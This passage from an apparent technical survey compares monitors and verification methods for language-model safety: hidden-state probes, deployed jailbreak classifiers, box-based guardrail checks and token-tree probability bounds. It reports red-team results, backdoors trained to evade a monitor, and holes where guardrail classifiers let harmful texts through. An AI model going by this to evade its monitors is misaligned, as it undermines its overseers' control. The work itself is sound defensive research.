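These comparisons omit the strongest control, an ordinary classifier given the same eight numbers at the same three positions. Any score based on clusters is a function of those numbers, so the best possible classifier on the numbers must do at least as well as the best possible score on the clusters. Clustering can still help in practice when there are few examples, because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate. ReGA has only 128 harmful examples, so this benefit could be real, but nobody has measured it.

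Several recent monitors track hidden states over time without sorting them into a finite set. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained small neural networks on many layers and combined the networks' outputs into one probability that the final answer would be harmful. They updated this probability after each token and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory. A second classifier uses features of the curve, such as its average, trend and final value.

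At each token, the probe keeps the largest value so far in each dimension of its internal vector. Averaged over all models and types of training data, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.925 on a standard test set, compared with 0.720 for probes that read only the last token. The last-token readings were also unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. ReGA reads only the last three positions by default, so it may have a similar weakness.

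The shape of the curve helped mainly where the basic probe was poor, because good probes had little room to improve. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the basic probe's AUROC was below 0.70, and adding the curve's features raised it by an average of 0.217. Some of these basic probes were worse than guessing. One scored 0.307, and reversing its output would have given 0.693. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, both versions caught only about 40% of harmful answers that came with safe-looking reasoning.

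*Before the Last Token* (2026) gives more direct evidence that sequences matter. It examines jailbreaks that a final-token probe missed and finds that signs of harm can appear earlier in the prompt and then fade. Its alternative to the probe compares two hidden Markov models, one for harmful prompts and one for benign prompts. Each has only two latent states, but its input is 64 continuous PCA coordinates per token instead of cluster labels. This method caught 236 of the 250 missed jailbreaks on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo 3. A small number of states can therefore be useful even when the monitor keeps continuous measurements.

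Another approach follows a hidden state from layer to layer instead of from token to token. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) calculate how much the hidden state at the prompt's last token changes between each pair of neighbouring layers. They compare each coordinate of that change with its normal mean and standard deviation. If a coordinate normally changes by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a change of 0.16 is three standard deviations above the mean.

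The monitor combines these deviations into one number per layer, then combines those numbers into a single score that accounts for correlations between layers. It requires about 200 normal prompts from the setting where it will run, and no harmful examples. The threshold is meant to flag 10% of normal prompts, but the actual rate was higher.

| Language model | Normal prompts flagged | Automatically generated jailbreaks flagged | Mild role-play jailbreaks flagged |
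|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 65.5% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 99% | 100% |

These catch rates are much higher than ReGA's, but they were measured on different jailbreaks and language models, and ReGA blocked only 3% of ordinary inputs. At the other monitor's false-alarm rates, a service with a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag at least 130,000 of them. That monitor also responds more to how unusual a prompt is than to how harmful it is. On Llama-3, it flagged only 27% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak wording.

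Min and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the monitor, but only with backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and later activates with a trigger. Training the backdoors to keep the monitor's score low made no difference under moderate pressure. Under the strongest pressure, one of three backdoors got past the monitor 76.5% of the time, and the other two 16.5% and 4.0%. They did not run the equivalent test for jailbreaks, in which the attacker adapts the prompt, and leave it to future work.

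### Continuous monitors in commercial use

AI companies have put continuous probes into commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation and smooths its scores over successive tokens. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

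People then spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system. In around 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is much stronger evidence than a test on a fixed set of jailbreaks, because the attackers could adapt. But the probe had a second classifier behind it, and both had far more training data than ReGA's 640 texts, so we can't tell from this result how much avoiding clusters helped.

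Google DeepMind has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. One of their solutions uses the highest token score instead of the average, so that harmless text in a long document does not dilute the score of a short harmful passage. They report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor.

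The evidence so far gives little reason to cluster hidden states just to improve detection. The main advantage of a finite model is that someone can analyse all of it, and ReGA makes little use of this. An engineer can see which clusters a text passed through and how each affected the score, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may not have a meaning people can recognise.

A continuous monitor can have a statistical guarantee that ReGA lacks. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict from a prompt whether the model would refuse it. They used conformal prediction, which sets a confidence threshold from separate validation data, and let the probe abstain below that threshold. On prompts from WildJailbreak, the probe made a prediction for more than 83% and was right in over 90% of those cases. Like a PAC guarantee,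 the conformal guarantee covers only new prompts from the same source as the validation data, not prompts that an attacker chooses.

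## Checking whole regions of a guardrail classifier's representation space

A guardrail classifier reads a prompt, or a prompt and its response, and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The service blocks text that scores above a threshold. Developers usually test such a classifier by attacking it, which covers only the attacks they try. Formal verification can cover every point in a region of the classifier's representation space at once. For text, the hard part is finding a region that corresponds to a recognisable set of texts.

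### Why a small ball means little for text

For image classifiers, researchers often check a small "ball" around an image, such as all images whose pixels are each within ε of the original's. Every point in the ball is an image, and if ε is small enough, they all look the same to a person. Text has no such neighbourhood, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A researcher can draw a ball around the vector that represents a text, but most points in that ball don't correspond to any text.

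Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this problem the embedding gap. They find that a small ball around a sentence's vector is easy to verify but contains few or no other sentences, while a ball large enough to contain many is hard to verify.

Sentences with nearby vectors can also differ in meaning. In one example, a chatbot must recognise when a user asks whether it is human. A language model rephrased one such question to ask whether the listener enjoys conversation. If both sentences fall in the same verified region, the proof guarantees that the chatbot will wrongly treat the second as asking whether it is human.

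Casadio and colleagues instead enclose several rewordings of a sentence in a box, which they rotate to fit more tightly. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more rewordings that were not used to build them.

### The worst corner of a box

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, adapt the rotated box to guardrail classifiers. They run known harmful texts through the classifier and record the final layer's hidden state at the one token position that represents the whole text. Each text becomes a point with d coordinates. They rotate the axes much as PCA does and define harm as the smallest box that contains all the points, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ along each axis.

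The classifier's last step computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, z = w·x + b, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The sigmoid always rises with z, so the point with the lowest z also has the lowest score. Each coordinate contributes to z separately, so the minimum over the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The minimum, z_min, is found by taking the lower limit of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of each coordinate with a negative weight. If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, so is the score of every other point in the box. Otherwise the box contains a point that the classifier would let through, which Kezins and colleagues call a safety hole. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, but the formula finds the lowest-scoring one in a single pass through the coordinates.

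Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is −1 and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful texts produce the points (1, 0) and (2, 2), so the box runs from 1 to 2 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second.

| Point | z | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a harmful text | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| (2, 2), a harmful text | 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| (1, 2), the worst corner | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

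The classifier catches both texts, but the box fails because of a corner with no known text. The result also depends on the shape of the box. A box rotated along the line between the two texts shrinks to the segment joining them. Every point on that segment has z = 1, so the rotated box passes.

The calculation is exact for the last layer. Rotating the box introduces no error, because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged. The same formula works for a linear probe, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues trained on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together. But the calculation does not cover the earlier layers, which determine where each text's vector lands, so it cannot show, for example, that a reworded harmful prompt stays inside the box.

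### Every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained their own three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 harmful texts in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech, and tested the classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 benign texts. For each classifier, they used one threshold that balances misses against false alarms and another low enough to catch all 100 harmful test texts. The two thresholds are the same for Llama. The counts of blocked benign texts below follow from the reported precision.

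| Classifier | AUROC | Balanced threshold | Harmful texts caught | Benign texts blocked | Low threshold | Benign texts blocked at low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |

The check found a hole for all three classifiers at both thresholds, whether it used one box around all the harmful texts or separate boxes around clusters of them.

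To find out why, Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the 10,000 texts inside the single box. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below even the low thresholds. One text that got through was a list of sexist remarks followed by an unrelated reply about news articles from Philadelphia. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the holes reflect real errors, not just the shape of the boxes.

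The errors are real, but an ordinary test on the same texts finds them without verification and also shows which texts caused them. The single box contains all 10,000 points, so one low-scoring text is enough to make it fail.

The explanation is less certain for the separate boxes. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, can leave unusual points out of every cluster, so the low-scoring texts may lie outside all the boxes. Kezins and colleagues also report only one result per set of boxes, so we can't tell how many boxes failed.

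### Why almost any large box would fail

A box with hundreds of dimensions would probably fail even if the classifier caught every known text. Suppose that all d coordinates contribute equally and independently to z, and that the box extends four standard deviations either side of the mean in each. The worst corner combines the worst value of every coordinate, so its z is 4√d standard deviations below average. That is about 111 for the standard GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 256 for Llama with 4,096. The lowest of 10,000 real texts would typically be only about four standard deviations below average. Real coordinates contribute unequally, which narrows this gap, but the worst corner can still be far from any representation a real text produces.

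The smallest convex region containing the known texts is their convex hull. Checking it adds nothing to checking the texts themselves, because a weighted sum over a convex hull always reaches its minimum at one of the original points. The hull therefore passes exactly when every known text scores above the threshold. It would also contain almost no new texts. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, find that in more than about 100 dimensions, new data points almost never fall inside the convex hull of earlier ones.

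Boxes contain more new texts than the hull does, but they also work poorly in high dimensions. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and tested them on the remaining 100. A single box captured 83% of these for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Using several boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28% but also captured more benign texts.

Kezins and colleagues say Llama's figure is low because its harmful representations are widely dispersed. The number of dimensions could also explain much of it, as with the box monitors for images. If the coordinates were independent, the box would capture about 86% of new points in 768 dimensions but only 44% in 4,096. The rotation may account for some of the remaining gap, because it favours directions in which the original points happen to vary little, and new points are likely to vary more in those directions.

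### Replacing the box with a probability distribution

Kezins and colleagues also describe harm with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of normal (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the harmful points. Because z is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each component of the mixture gives a normal distribution for z. The program converts the threshold τ to its z value, ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and calculates how much of the distribution lies above it. For example, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to z = 1.39, so if a component has a mean z of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, about 79% of it lies above the threshold.

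| Classifier | Share of the distribution above the balanced threshold | Share above the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 55% | 100% |

These percentages describe the fitted distribution, which may differ from how the texts are actually distributed. GPT-2 has the highest share at the balanced threshold, although it was the weakest classifier by AUROC. Llama flagged all 100 harmful test texts, but its share is only 80%. Its mixture leaves out correlations between coordinates, because fitting all of them for several components would take far more data.

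BERT's 100% is also misleading. At least one of the harmful texts used to fit the distribution scored 0.070, below the low threshold of 0.13. That threshold also blocked 59 of the 100 benign test texts.

For BERT, the mixture has only one component, so the calculation just fits a bell curve to the z values of the 10,000 harmful texts. Counting how many of those texts score above the threshold would be simpler and would not assume a bell curve. Counting could also give a PAC guarantee if the texts were fresh and independently drawn. The mixture result has no such guarantee because there is no bound on how far the fitted distribution is from the real one.

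### Whether a hole corresponds to a text

An attacker limited to sending text can exploit a hole only if some harmful text maps to the part of the box that the classifier lets through. Kezins and colleagues cannot produce such a text from the worst corner of the box, and they call turning a single final vector back into a prompt "fundamentally impossible".

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about how a transformer is built and trained, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. A vector that comes from a real prompt therefore identifies that prompt in principle. Their algorithm recovers the exact text by trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded hidden state, so it needs the hidden states at every position. *Recovering Input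 Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a problem that also assumes access to all of these states. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work.

The worst corner also may not come from any prompt. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so they produce only finitely many points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states, almost surely produces states that match no prompt. They warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same. Their theorem does not cover box corners, but a corner assembled from the extreme values of thousands of different texts seems just as unlikely to match a prompt exactly.

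However, an attacker needs only a harmful text on the wrong side of the threshold, not an exact match. The theorem does not establish how close the nearest prompt comes to a given point.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that an attacker who can freely choose the input vectors can make many common transformer designs produce almost any output vector. In a demonstration, they made GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after GPT-2 was trained. But real prompts can use only the fixed vectors in the model's vocabulary, and Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. The only confirmed failures of the guardrail classifiers are therefore the low-scoring texts already in the dataset.

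### What a passing box would guarantee

If Llama's box had passed, the guarantee would still have left out 77 of the 100 new harmful texts, even though they came from the same dataset. It also would not have covered kinds of harm missing from that dataset, such as help with weapons or self-harm. An attacker could look for a wording whose vector falls outside the box.

A pass could also guarantee false alarms. GPT-2's box had a precision of only 56%, so many of the texts in it were benign. If every point in that box scored above the threshold, the classifier would block all of those benign texts.

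The classifier's last layer is also simple enough that we already know it blocks all vectors on one side of a flat boundary. Which texts produce those vectors is still unknown and depends on the layers that the check leaves out.

### Other regions in language models

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn the boundary of a safe region instead of drawing a box around a harmful one. The safe region is a polytope, a region bounded by several flat surfaces, and they learn it from examples labelled safe or unsafe. During generation, their program checks the hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside the polytope, the program moves it back towards the safe side, changing it as little as possible.

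Across nine kinds of attack, this reduced the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. The training data included examples from the three most effective attacks on each model. The altered models, especially Ministral, also wrote incoherent text under many attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee. Even if the program kept every hidden state inside the polytope, someone would still have to show that those states lead to safe text.

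Chen and colleagues needed around 20 to 30 surfaces for their best defence. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) convert the hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once, and train a separate region for each category of harm. Two surfaces were then enough for 12 of 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracy between 95% and 99%. They also tried cones, which suit harmful examples that cluster around a direction. All their tests used data from the same source as the training data, and they leave adversarial attacks to future work. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses curved boundaries, which can fit more complicated regions, but the worst-corner formula doesn't apply to them.

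Boxes work better with fewer dimensions. *LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to reject non-medical questions put to a small language model fine-tuned on medical ones. The boxes have only 32 dimensions and enclose vectors taken from the part of the network that fine-tuning added. Tight boxes still rejected 77% of reworded medical questions, although training had encouraged the vectors for rewordings to stay close together. Boxes enlarged to accept 95% of ordinary medical questions rejected only 3% of the reworded ones and still rejected 95% of law questions, but they accepted 42% of biology questions. These figures are rough, with 100 questions per subject, but they show that a region tight enough to exclude other subjects can also exclude the same question in different words.

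A region has a clearer meaning if it is built from actual changes to a text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take the synonyms of each word in a sentence and form the convex hull of their input vectors. The combined region contains every sentence these substitutions can produce, along with many points that match no sentence. Ideally, a verifier would then propagate this region through every layer of the network, over-approximating at each step.

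Ladner and Althoff use such regions to check sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a hidden state into a short list of features people can label. A safety auditor might read these labels to decide whether a request is dangerous. For an autoencoder on GPT-2's sixth layer, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive the substitutions, even after training designed to make the autoencoder easier to verify. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. Because their verifier cannot yet handle the whole model, they build a new region at each layer from the hidden states of altered sentences, so their proofs do not connect the original text to the final output.

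## Bounding a language model's outputs by exploring its token tree

A tester can look directly at what a language model might write, rather than at which hidden states lead to harm. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can calculate the probability of any answer without waiting for the model to produce it. However, there are so many possible answers that it is difficult to do this for all of them.

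### One prompt as a tree

The possible answers to one prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each node stands for the text so far. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it.

Suppose a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. The probability that the model begins with "ls", which lists files, is 0.7. The probability is 0.2 for "echo", which prints text, and 0.1 for "rm", which deletes files. If the model stops after "ls" half the time, the complete answer "ls" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

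This tree is a Markov chain whose states are texts, like the chain of full context windows. Fixing the prompt removes most of the states, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 3 × 10^23 five-token answers. Any program can therefore check only a small part of the tree, and what its result means depends on how it treats the rest.

### LLMCHECKER and the likeliest branches

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has added k tokens. It assigns the remaining probability to a "leftover" state, where the text ends. It repeats this for every text it has kept, up to a chosen length.

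A scoring function then labels each text with a whole number, such as the number of male terms minus the number of female terms. The user states a property in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for claims such as "the probability of ever reaching a text with a positive score is below 0.05". Storm, a standard program for analysing Markov chains, calculates the probability exactly.

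The method relies on language models concentrating their probability on a few tokens. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens held an average of at least 90% of the probability for Google's Gemma models, though Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach that share. The chains still grew quickly despite this concentration.

| Property | Language model | Tokens added | States | Time to build and check | Probability |
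|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male terms after "The player won because" | Mistral-7B | 5 | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 |
| The same | Llama-2-7b | 5 | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 |
| The same | Gemma-7B | 5 | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 |
| Close copy of a novel's opening | Gemma-7B | 5 | 1,823 | 2 minutes | 0.33 |
| The same | Gemma-2B | 5 | 1,843 | 2 minutes | 0.06 |

These probabilities are exact for the truncated chain, but not for the language model. In the file-listing example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps "ls" and "echo" and moves the 0.1 probability of "rm" to the leftover state. LLMCHECKER would then report a probability of 0 that the answer begins with a deletion, although the model's actual probability is 0.1. Truncation is especially risky for safety properties because a well-trained model's harmful answers tend to start with unlikely tokens.

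The missing probability also grows with output length. The gender tests used α = 0.8. If the kept tokens held exactly 80% of the probability at each step, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, would remain on the explored branches after five tokens. Mistral's true probability of male terms could then be anywhere from 0.04 to about 0.7. A readability test used α = 0.6 over ten tokens, which could leave as little as 0.6%, or even less where the limit on the number of tokens kept per step applied first.

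Gross and colleagues say that their results apply to the truncated process, where they treat a probability of zero as verification that the model shows no bias. But the zero probability for Gemma-7B comes from a chain of only 94 states, and they note that the model did not produce useful output from that opening.

LLMCHECKER could give valid bounds with a small change. It does not rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1, so the probability of reaching a bad text in the truncated chain is a lower bound on the true probability, provided leftover states do not count as bad. Adding the probability of ending in a leftover state would give an upper bound.

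The 2026 paper *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* discusses earlier work that trains a hidden Markov model to imitate a language model, then calculates the probability that a text satisfies any given DFA. The calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model, but how well it applies to the language model depends on how closely the hidden Markov model imitates it.

### BEAVER and the unexplored probability

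*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) builds a partial tree in the same way but also tracks how much probability remains unexplored. Suppose the program has found complete, safe answers with a total probability of 0.6 and unsafe ones with a total of 0.1. The remaining 0.3 belongs to unfinished answers. The true probability of a safe answer therefore lies between 0.6, if all of these turn out unsafe, and 0.9, if all turn out safe.

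More exploration can only narrow this range. Suppose one unfinished answer has a probability of 0.2, and the program queries the language model for the probabilities of the next token. The model ends the answer safely with probability 0.5, continues with a forbidden token with probability 0.25, and continues with a harmless token with probability 0.25.

| | Safe and complete | Unsafe | Unfinished | Range for a safe answer |
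|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60–0.90 |
| After the step | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70–0.85 |

BEAVER stores the texts that have not broken the rule in a "token trie", a tree whose branches carry tokens and their probabilities. The ends of the branches form the "frontier", which contains complete and unfinished answers. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete answers, and the upper bound adds the probability of the unfinished ones.

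At each step, BEAVER expands the unfinished answer with the highest probability, which takes one forward pass (a single run of the network). The gap between the bounds equals the total probability of the unfinished answers, so expanding the most likely one could narrow the gap most. Choosing an unfinished answer at random, in proportion to its probability, took 1.4 times as many forward passes on a coding task and more than twice as many on a toxicity task. A rule that favoured branches near earlier violations also took longer.

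The original method requires a "prefix-closed" property, meaning that once a text breaks the rule, no continuation can repair it. "Never write rm" is prefix-closed, but "write a valid date" is not, because "2024" is not yet a full date and can still become one. A tester can often replace such a rule with a weaker one, here "write something that can still become a valid date". In a later revision of the paper, BEAVER also applies some checks only to complete answers. The bounds remain valid, but the program cannot use these checks to discard bad branches early.

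The proof that the bounds are sound relies on the program never discarding a safe answer. At the start, every answer continues from the root. When the program expands an unfinished text, each safe answer that begins with that text either ends there and joins the complete answers, or continues with another token. If it continues, the longer text must also obey the rule, because otherwise the finished answer would break it, so the program keeps the longer text on the frontier. Every safe answer is therefore either among the complete answers or begins with a text on the frontier. The continuations of a text cannot have a higher total probability than the text itself, so the upper bound is never too low. The lower bound is never too high because it counts only distinct, complete answers that the program has checked.

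### How tight the bounds are

The first version of the paper included 100 mathematics problems in which letters replace the names and numbers. Answers could have up to 32 tokens, and the program could use 100 forward passes per problem. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer were 0.395 and 0.439. Sampling complete answers and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones gave bounds of 0.356 and 0.704. Sampling wastes effort because it often draws the same answer again.

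The revised version has harder tests, each with 300 prompts that include instructions to misbehave. In the privacy test, the model must not reveal addresses from a collection of emails from the former energy company Enron. In the coding test, it continues a program cut off just before an insecure line. In the toxicity test, it completes a provocative sentence. Suresh and colleagues certify a prompt as risky if the upper bound on the probability of a safe answer is below 0.9, meaning more than 10% of answers break the rule. They certify it as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and otherwise leave it undecided.

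| Language model | Privacy: risky / safe / undecided | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |

BEAVER decides nearly all the privacy prompts because an email address is short and the model usually has only a few candidates. On these prompts, the average gap between the bounds was at most 0.043 for all five models tested. Code and ordinary sentences can continue in many ways, each with a low probability. A refusal, for example, can be worded in hundreds of ways. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap was about 0.25 on code and 0.22 on toxicity.

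Closing these gaps takes a lot of computation. The search stops when every unfinished answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance. On the coding test, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.39 to 0.15 but required 28 times as many forward passes.

### Truncated and full distributions

Truncating the tree is valid when the deployed model's outputs are truncated in the same way. Many services use top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Tokens outside this set cannot occur, so a program that checks the truncated tree checks the system people use.

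Suresh and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on the coding test with several settings. In their main tests, BEAVER drops unlikely tokens to reduce computation but adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds still hold for the full distribution.

| Sampling settings | Risky | Safe | Undecided | Average gap | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 | 0.248 | 1,134 |
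| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 | 189 | 9 | 0.011 | 305 |
| Always the likeliest token | 85 | 215 | 0 | 0.000 | 27 |

The second row shows that a common kind of setting removes most of the uncertainty with about a quarter of the computation. But the bounds hold only for that setting, so they no longer apply if a user can raise the temperature.

Even with fixed settings, two runs of the same test put between three and six of the 300 prompts in different categories, because the software that serves the model returns slightly different probabilities each time. The proof treats these probabilities as fixed, so a certificate for a prompt close to the 0.9 threshold may not hold on the next run.

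### Searching for rare harm

BEAVER explores likely answers first, so it can miss harm that occurs once in a million answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look specifically for harmful branches and add up the probabilities of the ones they find, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm.

To guide the search, the program takes 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. It averages the hidden states of each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction associated with harm. The search then prefers unfinished answers that are both likely and close to this direction. For each one, it tries up to 10 or 20 of the most likely next tokens and checks each result. When the checker finds harm, the program adds that text's probability to the total and stops exploring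 the branch. It uses half its budget this way and the other half extending promising texts with their most likely tokens.

Even if the direction is a poor guide to harm, the bound isn't wrong, because the program counts a branch only after the checker has confirmed the harm. With a poor guide, the program just finds fewer harmful branches. However, the bound is valid only if a harmful text remains harmful whatever follows, since the program counts the probability of all continuations.

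Each search used about 1,000 tokens. For comparison, Nazeri and colleagues used the same number of tokens to sample complete answers and calculated a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. None of the sampled answers were harmful, so the interval's lower limit was always zero. The results below are for searches that tried 10 tokens at each step.

| Subject of the prompt | Language model | Lower bound, temperature 0.4 | Lower bound, temperature 1 | Upper limit from sampling, temperature 1 |
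|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive, for a permitted use | Phi-4 | 4 × 10^−34 | 2 × 10^−14 | 0.264 |
| Explosive, for a bomb | Llama-3.2-3B | 2 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^−7 | 0.052 |
| Breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama-3.2-3B | 1 × 10^−14 | 8 × 10^−10 | 0.092 |
| Robbing a bank | Llama-3.2-3B | 1 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−8 | 0.102 |

These lower bounds are sound but not very informative. Every text has a nonzero probability under the full distribution, so a lower bound of 10^−34 adds almost nothing, and it does not rule out a much higher risk. For the bomb prompt at temperature 1, the true probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to about 5 in 100, and the upper limit holds only with statistical confidence. The harmful answers may be more useful than the bounds, since developers can train the model not to give them.

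It is also unclear which distribution the bounds describe. The algorithm uses the model's probabilities after applying the temperature and top-k settings. If that step rescales the remaining probabilities, the bound applies to the model sampled with those settings, not to its full distribution.

Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this search on two models, using 50 prompts per task and the same budget for both methods. BEAVER certified 19 coding prompts as risky on one model and 18 on the other, against 12 and 13 for the other method. On toxicity, it certified 8 and 47, against 6 and 20. The test favoured BEAVER because a prompt counted as risky only if more than 10% of its answers broke the rule, whereas the search by Nazeri and colleagues targets much rarer harm. That search can never certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on harm.

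*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of harmful answers directly, but without a guarantee. It changes a model's hidden states to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights each answer by how likely the original model is to write it. The estimate can be closer to the true probability than a very low bound, but it could be too high or too low.

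### Whether a service could use this at runtime

BEAVER's computing requirements are modest for a test before release but high for a live service. These figures are averages over five models, with 32 prompts running at once on one or two Nvidia H100 processors.

| Task | Maximum answer length | Forward passes per prompt | Wait for one prompt's result | Total time divided by number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
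| Privacy | 16 tokens | 19 | 3.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 133 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 538 | 123 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

ReGA's monitor, by comparison, took about 0.01 seconds per prompt. Nazeri and colleagues allowed answers of up to 128 tokens, but each of their experiments, including all its settings, took about an hour on an H100. They present their method as an offline evaluation tool.

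Longer answers make the problem worse. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely text has a probability of about 0.03 after 32 tokens and less than 0.001 after 66. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would not reach the end of a page-long answer, so its lower bound would stay near zero. It could still certify a prompt as risky if violations came early, but not as safe.

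Models that write out their reasoning before answering are especially difficult to bound. Suresh and colleagues sample the reasoning and bound only the short answer that follows it. With a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, nine of ten coding prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others. A bound computed after one sample therefore does not cover the prompt as a whole.

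All these tree searches also need next-token probabilities. BEAVER needs the whole distribution, without added noise. A developer has access to this distribution, but an outside auditor may not.

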